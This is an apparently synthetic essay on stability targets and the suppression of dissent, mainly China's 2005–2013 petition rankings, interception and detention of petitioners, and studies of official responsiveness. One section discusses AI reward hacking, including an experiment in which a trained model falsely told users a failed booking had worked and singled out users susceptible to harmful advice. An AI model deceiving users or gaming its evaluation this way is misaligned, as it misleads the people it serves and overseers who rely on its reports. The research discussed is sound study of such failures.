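# Harmony and stability as policy targets, and the suppression of dissent

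## Harmony, stability and the two ways to lower unrest

Many governments make social harmony or political stability a policy goal. Some measure progress by counting protests, petitions, complaints or critical posts, and treat a falling count as success. Officials can lower the count by dealing with what people complain about, or by making it harder and more dangerous to complain. Both policies can produce the same statistics, and the second is often cheaper. Much of the argument over harmony as a policy goal is about when such targets lead officials, or the AI systems that work for them, to address complaints and when they lead them to suppress complaints.

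Dissent is open disagreement with an authority or a majority, by speech, complaint, protest or refusal. It often comes from a grievance, which is a wrong or hardship that a person believes the authorities caused or should put right. A grievance can go unvoiced, and it can rest on a mistake. Redress removes the cause of a grievance or compensates the person for it, while suppression prevents or punishes its expression and leaves the cause in place. Governments use "stability" to mean that public order holds and authority continues without violent breaks. Officials usually judge stability by something narrower, measured unrest, which is the count of visible protests, petitions, complaints or critical posts. "Harmony" suggests that the different parts of a society work well together, but rulers have also used the word for a society in which everyone agrees, or appears to.

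### Harmony and sameness

Confucian writers distinguished those two meanings more than two thousand years ago. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the *junzi*, or exemplary person, "acts in harmony with others but does not seek to be like them", while the small man seeks to be like others but does not act in harmony with them (13.23, translated by Eno, 2015, in *The Analects of Confucius*).

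The traditional explanation of harmony is a comparison to a stew. It comes from a speech by Yanzi, a minister of the ancient state of Qi, which *Mixing water with water* (2013) gives in English. The cook combines water, vinegar, salt and meat, adds what is lacking and tempers what is too strong. A good minister does the same for his ruler by pointing out any faults in the plans the ruler approves and any merits in the plans he rejects. In Yanzi's account, this disagreement helps to calm the government and rid the people of the desire to struggle.

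When Duke Ding asks whether a single saying could destroy a state, Confucius answers that one comes close: a ruler's remark that what he loves most about his position is that no one contradicts him. In Eno's version, this silence does no harm if the ruler is good but may ruin the state if he is not. A ruler whom nobody contradicts, however, has lost the easiest way of finding out whether he is good. Elsewhere Confucius tells a disciple not to deceive a ruler but to be willing to offend him. He also says that rulers should worry less about poverty than about uneven distribution, and he ties even distribution, harmony and peace to the ruler's own safety. Here he is advising rulers to seek peace through something close to redress.

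The Confucian texts give good support to frank advice from inside the government, but much less to protest from below. The duty to contradict falls on ministers, and Confucius also says in the *Analects* that people should not plan the business of a position they do not hold, and that they should keep their speech compliant in a badly governed state. Roger Ames, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), reads the Confucian ideal as an inclusive harmony that makes the most of difference, but adds that it works through deference towards a centre and produces "consensus and orthodoxy".

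In September 2004, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the "socialist harmonious society" as a goal under Hu Jintao, then the party's general secretary. The gap between rich and poor had widened. Developers in league with local officials were buying farmers' land and reselling it at high prices, and mine owners with official protection were ignoring safety rules, which led to thousands of miners' deaths. So the slogan began, at least in part, as a promise to deal with grievances. But the resolution listed both coordinating different interests and maintaining social stability, and a local official could pursue stability without coordinating interests. Officials had more reason to do so once their yearly assessments included "stability maintenance", the party-state's name for preventing and containing protest. Within a few years, Chinese internet users were saying that a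 deleted post had been "harmonised". They also joked about river crabs, because the Mandarin for "river crab" sounds much like the word for "harmonious".

### The case for order

Order can be a serious aim as well as a pretext. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues in *The Leviathan* that everything else people value depends on it. He starts from the claim that people are equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or in league with others. Two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. Since neither can trust the other, each has reason to strike first, even if he would have been content with what he had. People fight for gain, for safety and for reputation, and Hobbes counts "a different opinion" among the trifles they fight over for reputation. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, nobody can rely on enjoying the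 fruits of his work, so there is no farming, trade, building or learning. His remedy is an agreement in which everyone gives up the right of self-government to one ruler or assembly with enough force to make people keep their promises.

Hobbes also argues against dissent in particular. He asks why people can't live together without a government when bees and ants can. Part of his answer is that many people think themselves wiser than those who govern, try to reform the state in different directions, and so drag it into civil war.

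Hobbes's definition of peace is demanding, however. He counts a known readiness to fight as war, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. A month without riots is therefore little evidence of peace. Hobbes would not object to fear itself, since his commonwealth depends on it, and elsewhere in the book he lets the sovereign decide which doctrines people may teach. But his argument starts from the dangers of violent death and the ruin of all industry, and a farmer's petition about stolen land poses little apparent threat of either.

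The American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, made a modern case for putting order before liberty, based on the record of newly independent and developing states. Successful coups had taken place in 17 of 20 Latin American countries in the two decades after the Second World War. A US Defense Department tally that he reprints shows 34 military conflicts worldwide in 1958 and 57 in 1965. He argues that cities, schools and mass media bring new groups into politics faster than parties, bureaucracies and other institutions can absorb them. He therefore considers the most important difference between countries to be their degree of government, not its form. Liberty requires order, in his view, though order can exist without liberty, because "authority has to exist before it can be limited". He adds that elections held before those institutions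 exist may only strengthen whoever is most disruptive.

Huntington argued that reform sometimes calms a country and sometimes acts as a catalyst for revolution, whereas American officials of the time assumed that land reform, housing and welfare would have a calming effect. A government that settles one grievance may encourage people to press others, so a ruler who hesitates to redress grievances for this reason is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

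The same book shows how an outside observer can misread calm. Its opening page groups the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as countries whose people overwhelmingly agreed that their political system was legitimate. In his foreword to the 2006 edition, Francis Fukuyama gives Huntington's argument for order considerable credit, citing the authoritarian modernisers of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. But he calls Soviet political development "something of a Potemkin village", a façade that looked powerful almost until it fell, because many people under the system, including senior party members, did not believe in it. He also reports a view that the Arab Middle East had become too stable, with resentment building under regimes that blocked participation. Egypt, Libya and Syria were among the countries he named, and all three had mass uprisings in 2011. Huntington was right that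 Soviet orders were carried out, but he mistook obedience for consent, and a government that counts protests can make the same mistake about its own population.

### Why the count stops working

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell said much the same of social indicators, and added that using an indicator this way distorts the social process it was meant to monitor.

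Protest counts are an especially exposed case, because they are a product of two quantities:

visible unrest = number of people aggrieved × share of them who speak up

As long as the share of grievances that lead to recorded unrest stays roughly steady, the number of recorded incidents rises and falls with grievances and is a useful measure for a government. Once officials' careers depend on that number, they have a reason to lower the share.

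An invented example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have a grievance and 10% of them protest, producing 100 recorded incidents. The local official has enough money to settle 100 grievances. If he does so, 900 people remain aggrieved, and if 10% of them protest, there are 90 incidents. If he, instead, spends the money on police visits and threats, the share who protest drops to 2% and there are only 20 incidents, but all 1,000 grievances remain unresolved. An official whose superiors judge him on incidents alone will choose the threats.

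The official's superiors could change the scoring by adding a penalty, w, for each unresolved grievance. His score would then be the number of incidents plus w times the number of unresolved grievances, and a lower score would be better.

| Policy | Grievances left | Share who protest | Incidents | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 600 | 1,100 |
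| Redress | 900 | 10% | 90 | 540 | 990 |
| Suppression | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 520 | 1,020 |

The official does better by offering redress when 90 + 900w is less than 20 + 1,000w, which means w is greater than 0.7. Below 0.7, the official still does better by frightening people.

The result depends on prices and on how people react. Without any penalty, redress would lower the count more than threats if the budget could settle more than 800 grievances instead of 100. That might be possible where one decision can fix the complaint, such as a broken pump or an unpaid wage bill. If settling 100 grievances encouraged others, so that 12% of the remaining 900 protested, the count would rise to 108, which is worse than doing nothing. This would be a small example of Huntington's catalyst. Threats can also backfire by creating new grievances. But at a 2% protest rate, the number of aggrieved people could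 grow to 4,500 before the count reached the 90 incidents that redress leaves, so an official who watches only the count would be slow to notice.

Once an official has used fear to reduce protest, he has even less reason to start settling grievances. When 10% of grievances lead to protest, he prevents one incident for every ten grievances he settles. If fear has cut that rate to 2%, he has to settle fifty to prevent one.

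To apply the penalty, someone has to count the grievances without relying on complaints. A survey is the obvious tool, but frightened people may not tell a surveyor the truth. This is a case of preference falsification (stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure), which helped East Germany look calm until 1989. Suppose the survey finds every grievance when people feel safe but only 95% of them when they are afraid. Suppression then scores 20 + 950w, and the penalty has to exceed 1.4, twice the earlier figure, before redress has the lower score. If the survey misses 10% of grievances when people are afraid, suppression scores 20 + 900w against 90 + 900w for redress, so suppression has the lower score whatever the penalty. The superiors would need information that fear distorts less easily, such as land records, wage accounts or inspections.

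### The same choice for an AI system

Developers train an AI system on a score that stands in for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for cases where training pushes a system towards outputs that raise the score but make the real outcome worse. A system that allocates a district's budget to minimise incidents has the same two ways to do so as a human official, with the same costs.

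*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a general version. It assumes that the quality of the work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are limited. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the agent follows the evaluation rather than the real aims of the person it works for. An aim that this person values at v but does not measure has a weight of only (1 − λ)v in the agent's choices. A measured aim gets an additional λr, where r is its weight in the evaluation. Effort therefore shifts away from unmeasured aims, which here means resolving grievances. The loss is small if λ is small, so the theorem does not show that every such system will behave badly. The core result goes back to a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which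 was not about machines.

Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial formal argument, that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation system itself. Suppressing complaints already degrades the system, because the measurement depends on the public's willingness to speak, and reducing that willingness is the easy way to get a good result.

A small experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to reduce complaints without fixing their cause. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking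 had worked, raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea, or carry on as if nothing had happened. Its ratings improved, but the user still had no ticket. In a separate setting where only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the fault hard to detect from its average behavior. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do this without anyone asking it to, but not how often deployed systems do it, because the model was small by today's standards and its users were simulated by other models.

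A better measure would help in both cases, but someone has to choose it. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that a society must negotiate what counts as an improvement before any system can optimise for it, and that this negotiation is politics by definition. For example, if the designers of software that predicts crime hot spots included the money lost in each crime, the software would mark out business districts and financial centres. Setting the penalty w is the same kind of decision, because it determines how much an unresolved grievance counts relative to a street protest. In the example, with the same software and budget, a ministry gets suppression if it sets w at 0.5 and redress if it sets w at 1.

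## China's petition rankings, 2005 to 2013

Between 2005 and 2013 the Chinese government ranked its provinces by how many of their residents took complaints to Beijing in ways it disapproved of. Lower governments kept similar tables of the counties and districts under them, and a local official could lose their job after several bad months in a row. The tables counted people who complained, whether or not anyone had dealt with the complaint. This would mean setting w, the penalty for an unresolved grievance, to zero in the earlier example of the district official.

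### How petitioning works

Petitioning, officially called *xinfang* ("letters and visits"), means taking a complaint to a government office, often one above the level that caused the problem. A farmer who loses land to a development scheme can petition county, city and provincial offices, and finally offices in Beijing. *Stability justice* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) cites an estimate of more than 10 million petitions a year.

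In a lawsuit, a judge who should be neutral hears both sides. The American human rights organisation Dui Hua explains that petitioning relies on an older idea, that an official who learns of a dispute will naturally see the right answer and restore harmony. But many of the disputes are with local officials themselves, over land, demolished housing or pollution. Petitioners therefore appeal to higher officials, hoping they are less corrupt and more sympathetic.

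Higher offices can do little for petitioners. The Chinese journalist Li Datong, in *China's unstable stability*, writes that the national petition agency can send local officials strongly worded messages or, at most, inspectors. Feng Chongyi (2013), in *The Dilemma of Stability Preservation in China*, repeats a 2004 report that the authorities addressed only 0.2% of petitions.

Central leaders keep the petition system anyway because they learn things from it that local officials would rather hide, but they also want calm in the capital. China Digital Times' *The Machinery of Stability Preservation* (2011), drawing on the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, reports the scholar Ying Xing's view that these aims conflict. Beijing wants ordinary people to monitor local governments by petitioning, but also orders those governments to control petitioning strictly.

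### The growth of stability maintenance

In *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, Wang and Minzner (2015) trace the control of petitioning to decisions the party took just after 1989. In the 1980s the party had two ways of dealing with crime and disorder. "Strike hard" campaigns brought mass arrests and very fast trials, with perhaps 10,000 executions in three years. "Comprehensive management" gave police, workplaces, schools and villages a standing responsibility for order, with targets tied to pay. Those targets were already producing false numbers by the late 1980s, when surveys found that many local police officers facing high quotas for solving cases failed to report crimes.

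The leadership made comprehensive management its main strategy in response to the Tiananmen protests and the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe. In February 1991 the party and the government ordered new committees for this work from the national level down to the counties, and smaller bodies in townships and villages. They also made social order part of every local leader's assessment and applied a one-vote veto, which meant that failing this one target cancelled an official's other achievements. A county leader who brought in factories and built roads could still lose a promotion over one large protest. Feng Chongyi notes that petitions to higher levels, like protests, could trigger the veto.

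Qiao Shi, the party's head of legal and security affairs, led this change, and he does not seem to have expected the result. In 1990 he had also praised a new law that let citizens sue officials, saying it would cause "trouble" that was "extremely necessary".

The apparatus grew over the next two decades. Specialised stability maintenance offices appeared in the late 1990s, and local police chiefs, rather than judges or prosecutors, ran them from day to day. Using a database of provincial legal and security leaders from 1978 to 2013, Wang and Minzner found that in the 1980s a province's court president was as likely as its police chief to chair the party committee that oversees both. By 2005 police chiefs chaired more than 40% of these committees, and court presidents had almost disappeared from the post. The national committee for comprehensive management had over 40 member organisations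 by 2007, including the tourism agency and the central bank. In 2013 a deputy township head in Sichuan resigned, complaining that stability work took four months of his year and left only four for "real" government work.

*Whither Weiwen?* reports that China planned to spend 700 billion yuan on public security in 2012, compared with 670 billion on defence. The public security budget also pays for ordinary policing, so it is a poor measure of what China spent on stopping complaints. Local figures are more informative. Keeping the blind lawyer Chen Guangcheng under house arrest cost 60 million yuan in 2011 and occupied more than 100 police and officials. The money passed through several layers of local government, and each took a share. Offices that depend on such funds have little reason to settle the grievances used to justify them.

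### The ranking and Hefei's rules

Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013) dates the national ranking to 2005. The system recorded where the petitioners in Beijing came from, compared the regions and punished those with high numbers. The lists covered "abnormal" petitioning, an official label for complaints taken to the wrong place or made in the wrong way, such as by gathering outside the leaders' compound instead of queuing at a reception office. Provinces passed the pressure on to cities, which passed it on to counties and districts.

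In May 2013 Wu Cunrong, the party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, proposed that from 1 June the city rank its counties and districts every month by their numbers of abnormal petitions and of group petitions at the provincial capital. Hefei set out the penalties in unusual detail. Dui Hua translated newspaper columnist Yao Wenhui's account of the rules.

| Months in a row among the two worst | Consequence |
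|---|---|
| One | City leaders invite the responsible officials to "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk |
| Two | The officials have to see the city party secretary in person |
| Three | The city dismisses the responsible officials or moves them to other posts |

A district that was among the worst two in June and July had until the end of August to get off the list. Settling a land dispute can take years, but officials can stop a petitioner at the railway station in an afternoon. The ranking was also relative, so each district that suppressed petitions made it harder for the others to stay out of the worst two. A district that halved its count could still face punishment if the others had cut theirs by more.

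Wu defended rankings on the grounds that they would push officials to resolve the matters within their power locally. This aim is reasonable because the official who set too low a price for a farmer's land is often the person best placed to raise it, and may ignore the farmer unless someone further up applies pressure. Beijing can't investigate millions of disputes itself, but it can easily count petitions. Yao accepts that the national rankings had the same purpose, and that they had some legal basis in the 2005 petition regulations, which required governments to hold negligent officials responsible.

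Yao objects that superiors judged officials by how many petitioners they "resolved" rather than by how many problems they resolved. The rankings could work as Wu intended only if redressing grievances was the easier way to reduce the number of petitioners, and in many places it wasn't.

### How officials lowered the count

The most common method was interception, in which local governments sent staff to Beijing to find their own petitioners and take them home. According to Li, Hebei province, which had a "zero-petition" target, sent 5,000 officials to the capital for the party congress of October 2007, and all the provinces together sent as many as 100,000. He gives no source for these totals, so they are best treated as rough. An official from Shandong told him that one interception cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan in travel, food and lodging.

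Many petitioners set off for Beijing again as soon as their guards relaxed, so local governments also detained them. They used "black jails", lockups with no legal standing, and "study classes", which were detention presented as instruction. They sent other petitioners to psychiatric hospitals or to labour camps, where the police could hold people for up to four years without trial. Local governments hired private firms for some of this work. Feng Chongyi describes how those from all over China paid Anyuanding, a Beijing security company, enormous sums to kidnap petitioners, lock them up and return them. Officials also pressed relatives and friends to talk petitioners into giving up, sometimes by putting the relatives' jobs at risk.

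Others paid petitioners to keep quiet. Li knew a woman who had spent ten years reporting a corrupt official from Guizhou, with evidence that a Beijing court had confirmed. Another Guizhou official offered her 800,000 yuan to drop the case, enough to pay for at least 40 interceptions. The deal would have done nothing about the corruption.

Local governments could also lower their count without contacting the petitioner, by bribing petition-office staff to delete the registration. *Caijing* described a "market" in stability maintenance, made up of liaison offices in the capital, security contracts and payoffs, and counted petition officials among those with an interest in expanding it.

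In an interview that appears in Dui Hua's *Escaping the Stability Quagmire Starts with Desensitization*, Yu Jianrong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that local officials under pressure from the assessment system "use violence or buy people off without principle". The practice of suppressing problems spread beyond petitions. In 2010, government departments in Hunan hid test results showing high levels of carcinogens in a brand of cooking oil, and gave social stability as the reason.

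### Whether petitions cause repression

These accounts come mostly from journalists and critics, who had good reason to pick the worst cases. *Petition and Repression in China's Authoritarian Regime* (2016) tests the connection statistically. A simple comparison of provinces would not be enough, because petitions may lead a province to spend more on its police, but harsh policing may also provoke petitions or frighten people out of making them.

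The study therefore uses an instrument, a variable that affects security spending only by changing the number of petitions. The instrument is each province's hydropower output following a change in national hydroelectricity policy. Dams flood farmland and displace villages, which plausibly leads to petitions. If output rises for reasons unrelated to local policing, any increase in security spending that follows should be caused by the extra petitions. The study found that petitions significantly increased provincial spending on the repressive apparatus. It concludes that petitioning may let the central government use less repression while causing far more of it in the system as a whole.

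This result is reliable only if hydropower affects police budgets through petitions alone, and it could also affect them in other ways. Dams bring in revenue, and a richer province can spend more on everything. Much of China's hydropower comes from Sichuan and Yunnan, and Sichuan's Tibetan areas give its government separate reasons to spend on security. Researchers can adjust for income and region, but it is much harder to adjust for other forms of protest, since people who lose their homes to a reservoir may block roads and fight the police as well as petition. The result is therefore decent evidence that disputes over dams raise security spending, but weaker evidence that peaceful petitions do so on their own. Governments also don't always respond to such disputes with police. *Repress or Redistribute?* finds that local governments in resource-rich regions spend relatively little on coercion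 and provide generous social security benefits instead.

### How the targets fed unrest

Carl Minzner, an American legal scholar, argued in 2009 that China's target systems help to cause the riots for which officials are punished. The targets hold officials liable whether or not they were at fault, and often for what their subordinates did. The central government relies on these systems because it has few other ways to control a huge bureaucracy. Wang and Minzner later described how the systems change the public's behaviour.

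Residents learn that their county leader will be penalised if a group of them petitions in Beijing. They can then bargain by threatening a group petition, and the threat works whether or not their complaint has legal merit. Some leaders give in, which shows the neighbours that organising works. Others use force, which creates a new grievance and gives the victims a stronger reason to appeal to someone higher up. The central government sees more unrest and raises the penalties, and this increases the residents' bargaining power.

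The priority given to stability also weakened the courts, which might otherwise have offered an alternative to petitioning. By 2005 party leaders had decided that lawyers who organised aggrieved citizens were a danger to stability, and they began to close the legal channels those lawyers used. According to Li, when an area had many similar cases, such as disputes over low compensation for demolished homes, the government would order district courts to stop hearing them. The people affected then had little choice but to petition.

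Wang and Minzner are right to say only that these policies "may" be partly responsible for the rise in protest. Their evidence, which consists of party documents, speeches and the careers of officials, shows when the incentives changed, but it can't separate their effect from that of land seizures, factory closures and the spread of mobile phones over the same years.

In April 2010 a team of sociologists at Tsinghua University, led by Sun Liping, reached a similar conclusion in a 30-page report, which argued that pursuing stability at any cost was making society less stable. Officials used "stability funds" to buy off potential troublemakers, so people learned to make trouble. The resulting rule, according to the report, was a major settlement for a major fuss, a small settlement for a small fuss, and "no fuss, no settlement". *Costs of maintaining stability in China* (Kelly 2010) describes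 the report in English.

The report's main example is housing. When a developer wants to clear a neighbourhood, the residents could negotiate as a group, but officials treat organised groups as a threat to stability and block them. With no group to bargain with, the developer offers too little, the residents protest, and the local government pays to suppress the protest. The report argued that stability maintenance had thus become a tool for predatory developers. It recommended rules for handling conflicts of interest instead of attempts to eliminate them, along with some separation of powers at the local level. Kelly thought much of this was a utopian wish-list, but he considered the advice about rules practical.

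Criticism also came from outside Tsinghua. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *摒弃压力维稳 规范政府角色* (2010), whose title calls for an end to pressure-driven stability maintenance, records a workshop of more than ten scholars that June. After a day of argument, they still disagreed on some points but agreed that the system burdened local governments, held back reform and encouraged radicalism among the poor. Sun was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had supervised Xi Jinping's doctoral thesis. But another report by his team, which said in January 2012 that stability maintenance had set the tone of the previous ten years, disappeared from Chinese websites, according to the China Media Project.

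### After the national rankings

The national petition office stopped issuing its lists in March 2013. Hefei later announced its own table, so local governments evidently could want a ranking even without Beijing's lists. That November, the *Beijing News* reported a plan to scrap the ranking system. Yao had warned that interception would outlast the rankings. Petitions bring local officials' conduct to their superiors' attention, so officials have reason to stop them even without rankings.

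In December 2013 the government also abolished the labour camps, which removed a common way to detain petitioners. Feng and Zeng argue that some local authorities turned to the criminal courts instead. The usual charge was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that covers intimidation and disorder in public places. The number of published criminal cases related to petitioning almost doubled between 2014 and 2018.

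They collected all 92,494 published judgments on this charge from those five years and found 2,314 that involved petitioners. They then randomly selected an equal number of other cases from the same provinces and years, for a total of 6,239 defendants. Defendants in the sample spent an average of 30 weeks in detention before trial. Petitioners spent about nine weeks longer than the others, after adjusting for the type of act, the number of defendants, legal representation and other factors. Petitioners also received longer custodial sentences, and 23.6% of them got probation, compared with 44.5% of the others. Fewer petitioners had a criminal record (3.6%, compared with 8.8% of the others), so a worse criminal history does not explain the gap.

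Petitioners' cases may still have been more complicated in ways the adjustments missed. The judgments in their cases were more than twice as long. Feng and Zeng take this as a sign that courts were being careful to justify themselves, but it could also reflect more complicated cases, which take longer to investigate. Complexity is a less likely explanation for their evidence on timing. In the week before a national military parade in September 2015, police detained 64 of the petitioners in the sample. Only half had committed the alleged offence in the previous four weeks, and 26 had committed it more than two months before. In the same weeks of the other four years, 73.8% of detentions came within four weeks of the offence. The police appear to have delayed acting on old offences until they needed people off the streets.

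Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, also revived the "Fengqiao experience". It is named after a district in Zhejiang province where, in the early 1960s, local people watched and reformed supposed class enemies themselves instead of handing them over to higher authorities. Mao Zedong recommended this practice to the rest of the country in 1963. The term now means settling disputes where they arise so that they don't reach a higher level. Wu said the Hefei rankings had a similar purpose. China had more than 1,300 "Fengqiao-style" police stations by 2025, and Chinese police began a pilot version in Solomon Islands that year.

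For *Engagement without Resolution* (2025), Huan He interviewed more than 60 officials in one district of a large eastern city in 2022 and 2023. Neighbourhood and subdistrict offices, the lowest levels of government, had to respond first to more than 85% of the types of complaint classed as petitioning or stability matters. But departments of the district government above them mostly kept the power to inspect, fine and close businesses. When one neighbourhood office asked the district education bureau to deal with an illegal kindergarten, the bureau told the office to handle it alone. The office's staff eventually used personal connections to put pressure on the owners. Another office asked a district department to enforce the law in a dispute, and received a formal letter ordering it to fix the problem by a deadline.

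A scheme called "whistle-blowing" lets low-level offices summon the departments that have the necessary powers. Officials complained that departments often sent a junior employee to take a photograph as proof of attendance, which was enough because the district scored departments mainly on whether they turned up and how promptly.

Huan He reports that the number of "non-normal petitions" reaching higher governments is still a "hard target" in officials' assessments, and that missing it can mean lost points, public criticism or formal discipline. The interviews are a better guide to how the targets worked in 2022 and 2023 than to their exact weight in 2026. Since Hefei's rules, many assessments have come to include the complainant's satisfaction. This gives officials some reward for redressing grievances, much as a positive w would, if complainants feel free to say they are dissatisfied.

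Officials also told Huan He that district departments cooperate more readily during politically sensitive periods and when a petition is collective or "abnormal". A resident who petitions alone through the official procedure outside those periods is therefore less likely to get help than one who breaks the rules as part of a group.

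## When fear of unrest makes officials respond

The officials Huan He interviewed described a pattern that other researchers had already measured across most of China. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent a request for help to 2,103 county governments, randomly varying a sentence or two. Governments were about a third more likely to reply when the request mildly hinted at group action. A stability target can therefore lead officials to respond to people who complain, as well as to suppress them, although a reply falls short of resolving the complaint.

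### A request to 2,103 counties

Most Chinese counties run websites where residents can post questions and complaints. The researchers found such forums in 2,227 of 2,869 counties and managed to post on 2,103 of them. They wrote as an invented man who, like his wife, had lost his job. His mother was ill and he was struggling to pay his son's school fees. His residential committee, the neighbourhood body that takes applications, had told him he did not qualify for dibao, a cash benefit for households whose income falls below a level set by the local government. He asked the county to help his family get it.

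About a quarter of the counties received only this plain request. In the second group, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together about this situation". In the third, he said he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the fourth, he said he was a long-standing Communist Party member who had always followed the party's leadership. Chen and colleagues assigned the versions at random within each prefecture, the level of government between province and county, so every region got a similar mix. They checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days and counted any that were not automated, even those that only asked for more details.

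| Request | Posts | Any reply | Reply visible to the public | Reply explaining how to get dibao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 519 | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Threat to act with others | 525 | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to report to superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% | 18% |

The threat to act with others raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to report to superiors raised it by 8. The difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance, and so could the 4-point effect of claiming loyalty. Most people who commented on the wording beforehand thought the hint of group action was too mild to have a measurable effect. Jinwen Wu, a predoctoral fellow at Stanford, later reran the analysis on the original data and found the same pattern.

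The threats also affected whether officials replied publicly. The public could read 66% of the replies to plain requests, 76% of the replies to the threat of group action, and 64% of the replies to the threat to report upwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that one public answer can reach everyone who shares a complaint with little effort, while a private answer to a resident who threatens to report an official to superiors keeps the bad news from spreading. They had not predicted this difference before seeing the data, so the explanation is more tentative than the main result.

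A reply rate of one in three is not low by international standards. Marginal Revolution's *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021) describes parallel experiments in which researchers asked the mayor's office in more than 6,000 cities how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36–37% of the requests, and American cities answered 22%. The comparison with the dibao experiment is loose, because a question about business procedures is easier to answer than a plea from a family that has already been refused.

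Because the sentences were assigned to counties at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the threats caused the extra replies. It is much weaker evidence about redress, because the family did not exist and Chen and colleagues measured only the online replies. Almost half of the replies to the plain request either put the man off or sent him to another office. The experiment also can't show whether officials feared for their yearly assessments or just wanted to avoid the disruption of a protest.

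Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals, in which about 10% of respondents had taken a complaint or suggestion to their local government. Of those, 55% said the government had helped them with their problem. That share is fairly high, but it excludes people who were too frightened or discouraged to complain.

### Complaints that stop on the way up

A threat to tell an official's superiors works only if the superiors might hear about the problem. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) examines how much they hear, using emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China, which the paper calls J. Prefecture. The department searched the internet for complaints about local matters and summarised them in regular reports. It sent some of these reports to the province and kept the others inside the prefecture, so Pan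 and Chen could see which complaints it had not passed on.

Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 complaints and passed on 590. It passed on only 17 (22%) of the 78 that accused the prefecture government itself of wrongdoing, compared with 43% of the rest. This 21-point gap barely changed when Pan and Chen adjusted for the tone of the complaint, the number of people affected and whether the problem needed the province's help.

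The department also seems to have protected counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders. It forwarded 38% of complaints about wrongdoing in the six counties where at least two of the prefecture's top leaders had been born or had worked, and 50% of those about other counties. This evidence is weaker, because the difference meets only a loose standard of statistical significance in the full model. The department sent the province a complaint accusing a county police station chief of torturing suspects into confessing, but not one from another county alleging that officers had beaten people outside an official conference on petitions and social stability.

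Complaints that concerned more than one household were also 46 percentage points less likely to reach the province than those that concerned only one. This suggests that provincial officials heard least about the problems that many people shared, but the figure rests on few cases, because only about one complaint in twenty concerned a single household.

The propaganda department could censor only the websites that the prefecture ran, which carried 16% of the complaints. Most of the other complaints stayed online, where provincial officials could have read them, but apparently nobody at that level was looking systematically, so the department did not need to delete much. It had little reason to report the complaints to the province, because the prefecture's own leaders decided whether the department's head got promoted.

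Pan and Chen studied only the emails of a single prefecture. Its officials may have told the province more by telephone or in meetings, and the complaints were unproven accusations. But J. Prefecture was about average for China in wealth and trade, and its leaders had common career incentives. If counties behave the same way, an official who fears a report to his superiors can either help the resident or keep the report from reaching them.

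### Cash and policy changes

When people protest in the streets, officials often do much more than reply politely. For *The Power of Instability* (2013), the sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang did fieldwork among the low-level Chinese officials who deal with protests, and found that much of the work was bargaining. Officials paid for calm, often in cash, and protesters learned roughly how much they could get for their disruption. Officials also steered people into slow legal and bureaucratic procedures and built personal ties with residents who could help keep their neighbours quiet.

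Lee and Zhang argue that paying protesters takes the politics out of unrest. A dispute about whether the government may do something becomes a dispute about how much it will pay. The money may fully compensate a worker who is owed wages, but it may cover only a fraction of the loss for a family whose land was taken, and the officials who took the land can do the same in the next village. The Tsinghua sociologists' rule of "no fuss, no settlement" also applies, so people who don't protest get no payment.

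Protest has also changed national policy. Heurlin (2016), in *Protest and Policy Outcomes under Authoritarianism*, quotes a shopkeeper who was facing eviction in 1997 and saw no point in protesting, because "you go to jail and the others get the best apartments". By the early 2000s local governments were frequently buying protesters off instead. The central government went further by greatly raising compensation for farmers whose land the state had taken and replacing officially set payments for demolished homes with market compensation. These changes addressed the cause of many complaints at once, including those of people who had never protested. This suggests that a government preoccupied with stability does not only suppress dissent.

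The concessions were uneven, however. Some provinces set up social security for landless farmers before Beijing told them to, while others delayed for a decade or more. Heurlin attributes this to petition offices, which receive far more complaints than they can study and so rank them by strength, measured mainly by the number of protest events. This crowds out groups that protest less, such as community and substitute teachers, who got no comparable change in policy. Large protests could also fail. Tens of thousands of farmers protested against low compensation for the Pubugou dam, but the political scientist Andrew Mertha, whose study Heurlin discusses, concluded that they had no effect on the project.

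### Migrants who could stay

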